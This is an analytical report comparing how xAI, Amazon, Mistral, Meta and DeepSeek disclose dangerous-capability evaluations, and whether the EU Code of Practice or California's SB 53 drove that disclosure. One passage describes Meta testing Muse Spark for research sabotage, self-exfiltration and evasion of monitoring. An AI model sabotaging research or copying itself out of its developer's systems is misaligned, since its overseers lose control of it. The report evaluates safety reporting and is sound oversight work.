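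The questionnaire covers seven subjects, from identifying risks to research funding, and Amazon answers mostly by describing its procedures. It says yes when asked whether it uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and refers to its earlier answers. To explain how it shares its evaluation results, it points to the Nova Premier report. Many other answers refer to a section of the framework.

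The submission is useful because it brings together information on security, incident handling and staff training that would otherwise take time to find, and it describes how Amazon filters prompts and answers. But it says only that Amazon's assessments help its models stay within safety thresholds. The Nova Premier report, which Amazon cites as an example of its transparency, shows that the model answered 44 weapons-related prompts that experts thought it should definitely have refused.

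### The six tests

The July 2026 paper has its own column because Amazon does not say which model it concerns.

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | July 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical result | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an unnamed model |
| Pre-mitigation testing | Not shown, and filters were active in some tests | Not stated | Partly, as the study came before the added radiological safeguards |
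| Published threshold | In words only | In words only | Yes |
| Identified outside testers | Nemesys and METR | Nemesys and METR | Nemesys |
| Publication by release | No, about ten weeks late | No, about eight weeks late | No |

Amazon names its outside assessors and describes what they did, whereas xAI doesn't name the outsiders who examined its models' most dangerous abilities. But xAI tests its models without safeguards and publishes the scores, while Amazon doesn't make clear whether its own benchmark scores show its model's full abilities. Amazon could fix this by stating, in one sentence per test, which safeguards were active.

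The thresholds stated in words only partly pass the fourth test, because a reader can compare them with the result of an uplift study but not with a score of 29% on virology questions. The July 2026 paper solves this problem for weapons by setting numerical limits. It is the only document from the three companies that gives both a measured effect on people and the level at which the developer would consider that effect material. The paper became available about seven months after customers had to choose whether to use Nova 2.0 Lite.

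## Outside assessments and a comparison with developers that did not sign

Outside assessors give xAI, Amazon and Mistral low scores, but most of these scores measure company policies or general openness rather than evidence about dangerous capabilities. A comparison with developers that did not sign the Code is better evidence of its effect. Meta refused to sign but still published a detailed assessment of Muse Spark, one of its 2026 models, while Mistral signed and appears to have published nothing similar.

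### Scores for policy text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, adapted its 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework got 0% if it did not mention the subject and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

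| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Anthropic came first with 34%, and Mistral had no framework to score. The researchers chose an aspirational standard, which partly explains the low scores. But they calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision already in use for each criterion.

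xAI's 5% for treating risks, which covers safeguards and security, was the lowest of the twelve. It did better at identifying risks, partly because only xAI and Meta had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways for how harm might occur. These scores predate xAI's framework of June 2026, which would probably lose points for its missing specifics, though it might gain some for its fuller treatment of cyberattacks.

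Stelling and colleagues measured what companies promise and did not count model cards, so Amazon got no credit for its benchmark scores and weapons study. They also only checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with thresholds too high for a dangerous model to reach. They cite xAI as an example of the gap between commitments and practice because it had promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

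The ranking depends on what each assessment measures. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this one, while ailabwatch, which covers safety practice more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, counted all public documents, so it can't show whether frameworks have improved since.

### Scores for general openness

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 awards up to 100 points for disclosures, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Mistral received 18 points for Medium 3, none of them for evaluating risks.

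xAI also did badly. The first 26 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* cover training data and computing, and xAI earned one point on them, for disclosing that it owned the computing cluster. The company had boasted that it trained Grok 3 with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models, and its website said the cluster had 200,000 chips. Stanford CRFM gave no points for this because xAI did not say how much computation the training took or how many of the chips it used. Outsiders need the first of these figures to check whether a model exceeds the thresholds in EU and California law.

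Signing the Code's Transparency chapter would not necessarily have raised xAI's score, because the chapter does not require companies to make this information public. Grok 3 and Medium 3 also came out before the Code, so the Code could not have affected either score.

### Grades for safety practice

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas. Amazon was not among the nine.

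| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring evidence of dangerous capabilities, because it covers tests that companies have carried out. It also covers outside reviews, rewards for people who find flaws, and controlled studies of whether a model helps people cause harm, which is why xAI got only a D- even though it publishes scores from tests with the safeguards off. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of data on AI research and weak efforts to draw out the model's abilities.

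xAI's fall from D to F is weak evidence that its capability reporting has become worse. The reviewers looked at Grok 4.1, even though xAI had published its card for Grok 4.20, with a much fuller assessment of loss of control, almost two months before the deadline. xAI's June framework and its cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came too late for them to consider. The institute had also added indicators on real-world incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI severely for sexualised images that people made with Grok.

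Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some of the indicators. For example, a developer can't easily stop people from removing safeguards once they have downloaded the weights. But Mistral could test an open model for dangerous capabilities before release, as other companies do with closed ones.

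The reviewers complained that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials with human participants on the flagship models under review. Amazon, which was not among the nine, has published such a trial, though it did not name the model.

The index is also a poor test of whether signing the Code improves disclosure, because signing is one of its indicators for information sharing. Companies can gain credit in the same category for endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not do. The grading sheets behind the index are more useful than the grades because they list what each company reported for a particular model.

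### What Meta published for Muse Spark

According to the grading sheets, about 56 pages of Meta's safety report on Muse Spark deal with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI's card for Grok 4.6 has six pages on hacking, biology and chemistry.

The chemical and biological results are the most informative. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, one that does not refuse dangerous requests, on scientific knowledge, troubleshooting laboratory work and using computational biology tools. Meta concluded that the model met its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks it had considered. It judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be "moderate or lower". Meta ran some sensitive tests without giving the model outside tools, and said that those scores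 were therefore a lower bound.

This is more than xAI has said about any recent Grok model, because xAI has not published the thresholds it uses.

To assess the risk of cyberattacks, Meta gave the model a standard set of hacking tools and up to 30 attempts at each Cybench challenge. It also tested the model on more realistic problems and on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. It concluded that the overall risk was moderate. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta used a helpful-only version of the model for the social engineering tests, but records no such version for the other hacking tests, so refusals may have lowered some scores.

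Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. It tested whether the model could speed up AI development, sabotage research or copy itself out of Meta's systems, and whether monitoring would reliably catch misbehaviour. Meta judged the model too limited to carry out the long, creative projects that would make AI development hard to keep up with.

The report does not assess harmful manipulation, and the reviewers criticised Meta's framework for not disclosing its thresholds in enough detail. Readers know that Muse Spark reached the "high risk" level but can't fully check how Meta defined it. Still, the report names its tests, gives quantitative results and includes pre-mitigation testing for the most serious risk, so it meets the three criteria for a substantive capability report, as xAI's cards do.

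According to thezvi's *AI #190*, Meta has since released a newer model, Muse Wonder. Muse Spark is therefore evidence of Meta's reporting in the first half of 2026, and Meta may have reported more or less on its later models.

### What DeepSeek published

The grading sheets record no dangerous capability results for DeepSeek's V4 model, whether on biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception or manipulation. They also record no description of how DeepSeek would draw out the model's full abilities. The entries for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max are the same. Neither company has published a framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that neither made the Seoul commitments.

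DeepSeek releases its models' weights and intermediate versions from training, which helps outside researchers study them. Like Mistral, it leaves others to find out what its models can do.

The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses risks from the most advanced models or specifies how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its evaluations focus on cyberattacks.

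A published test score is not always a sign of safety reporting. Z.ai, a third Chinese developer, states in its technical report on GLM-5 that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a hacking test that xAI also uses. Z.ai presents the score as an achievement and does not connect it to any assessment of risk.

### Signing and state law compared

If signing the Code led companies to publish capability evidence, signatories should publish more of it than comparable companies that did not sign. The table separates the effect of signing from the possible effect of California's SB 53.

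| | Covered by SB 53 | Not clearly covered by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code | xAI: scores without safeguards, but no public thresholds. Amazon, if covered: scores and a large weapons study | Mistral: no results found |
| Did not sign | Meta: a detailed report, including results without safeguards for chemical and biological risks | DeepSeek: no results recorded |

Signing the Code makes no obvious difference in either column. Meta's report on Muse Spark is at least as informative as xAI's model cards, and Mistral has published as little as DeepSeek. The companies that publish results are those that SB 53 covers or probably covers.

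SB 53 does not fully explain this, because Amazon and xAI had both begun to publish results before California's governor signed it. The large companies that the law covers also have the money to run these tests, and their models are more likely to produce worrying results. These companies might have published something even without the law.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 fit the pattern somewhat better than the Code does. Amazon, Meta and xAI made the commitments and published frameworks, while DeepSeek never made them. But Mistral made them and published no framework, so a voluntary promise was not enough to ensure publication, as with the Code.

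Harmful manipulation offers a cleaner test of the Code's influence, because the Code covers it and SB 53 does not. The Code has not made manipulation results routine in the three companies' public documents. xAI stopped reporting its only manipulation test in July 2026, Amazon's safety reports on its Nova models don't cover the subject, and Mistral has published nothing on it. The companies may have sent results to the AI Office without publishing them.

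### Limits of the comparison

The table contains only five companies, and moving one of them could change the result. If SB 53 covers no Nova model, Amazon belongs in Mistral's box, which would then include a company that has published a good deal. Mistral's silence is also weak evidence about the safety chapter if none of its models has systemic risk.

The AI Act also binds companies that did not sign the Code, including Meta. If Muse Spark has systemic risk and is on the EU market, Meta must evaluate it and show the AI Office how it complies, possibly through a gap analysis against the Code. A company can therefore follow much of the Code without signing it, in which case comparing signatories with other companies would understate the Code's effect.

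Models also became more capable over the same months. A company has little to report about a model that can't help with a weapon, but it needs to explain why it is releasing one that reaches a "high risk" level. Some of the growth in reporting since 2025 would probably have happened without any new rules.

Public criticism is another possible cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (December 2025) put Meta and xAI among the "stragglers", partly because they disclosed so little. Meta has since moved up two places in the index. Its improvement could be a response to such criticism, SB 53, the AI Act or a change of leadership, but the public record does not show which of these mattered.

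### The case that the Code improved reporting

The best evidence that the Code increased disclosure comes from xAI. In the summer of 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a finished framework and its first model card three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. It has continued to publish model cards since.

Supporters of the Code can also argue that it has raised standards across the industry. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta, xAI and three other leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Assessors now have an official list of what good testing involves, and the institute gave its reviewers extracts from the Code to help them assess companies. On this view, Meta's report is partly a result of the Code.

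However, xAI was also late with the framework it had promised at Seoul and was facing press criticism over Grok 4. The timing is suggestive, but the evidence is limited to one company in one month. The institute's assessment of the new frameworks also weakens the wider argument. It described them as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI dropped the numbers from its framework in the same version that adopted the Code's vocabulary. Companies may be learning more from the Code about how to describe risk management than about how to publish evidence of it.

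### The case that it did not

Sceptics can point out that the Code was neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the disclosures in the table. Amazon published capability scores before the Code existed, Meta published a detailed report without signing, and Mistral signed but published no results. This is roughly what one would expect from the Code's wording, which never requires a company to publish a score.

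Defenders of the Code have a good answer to part of this criticism: the Code's main product is the confidential Model Report, so public documents don't show most of its effect. The Code may have led xAI and Amazon to test more carefully, and Amazon's weapons study did become much larger after the company signed. Most of these documents also appeared before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Companies may publish more once the Office begins to question their judgement that a summary is unnecessary.

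That answer is convincing about testing, which outsiders can't observe, but much less convincing about publication. A signatory that already has the full results for the AI Office could publish the main scores with almost no extra work. After more than a year, Meta, which refused to sign, has made the clearest public statement from any of these five companies that a named model had crossed a danger threshold before safeguards were applied.
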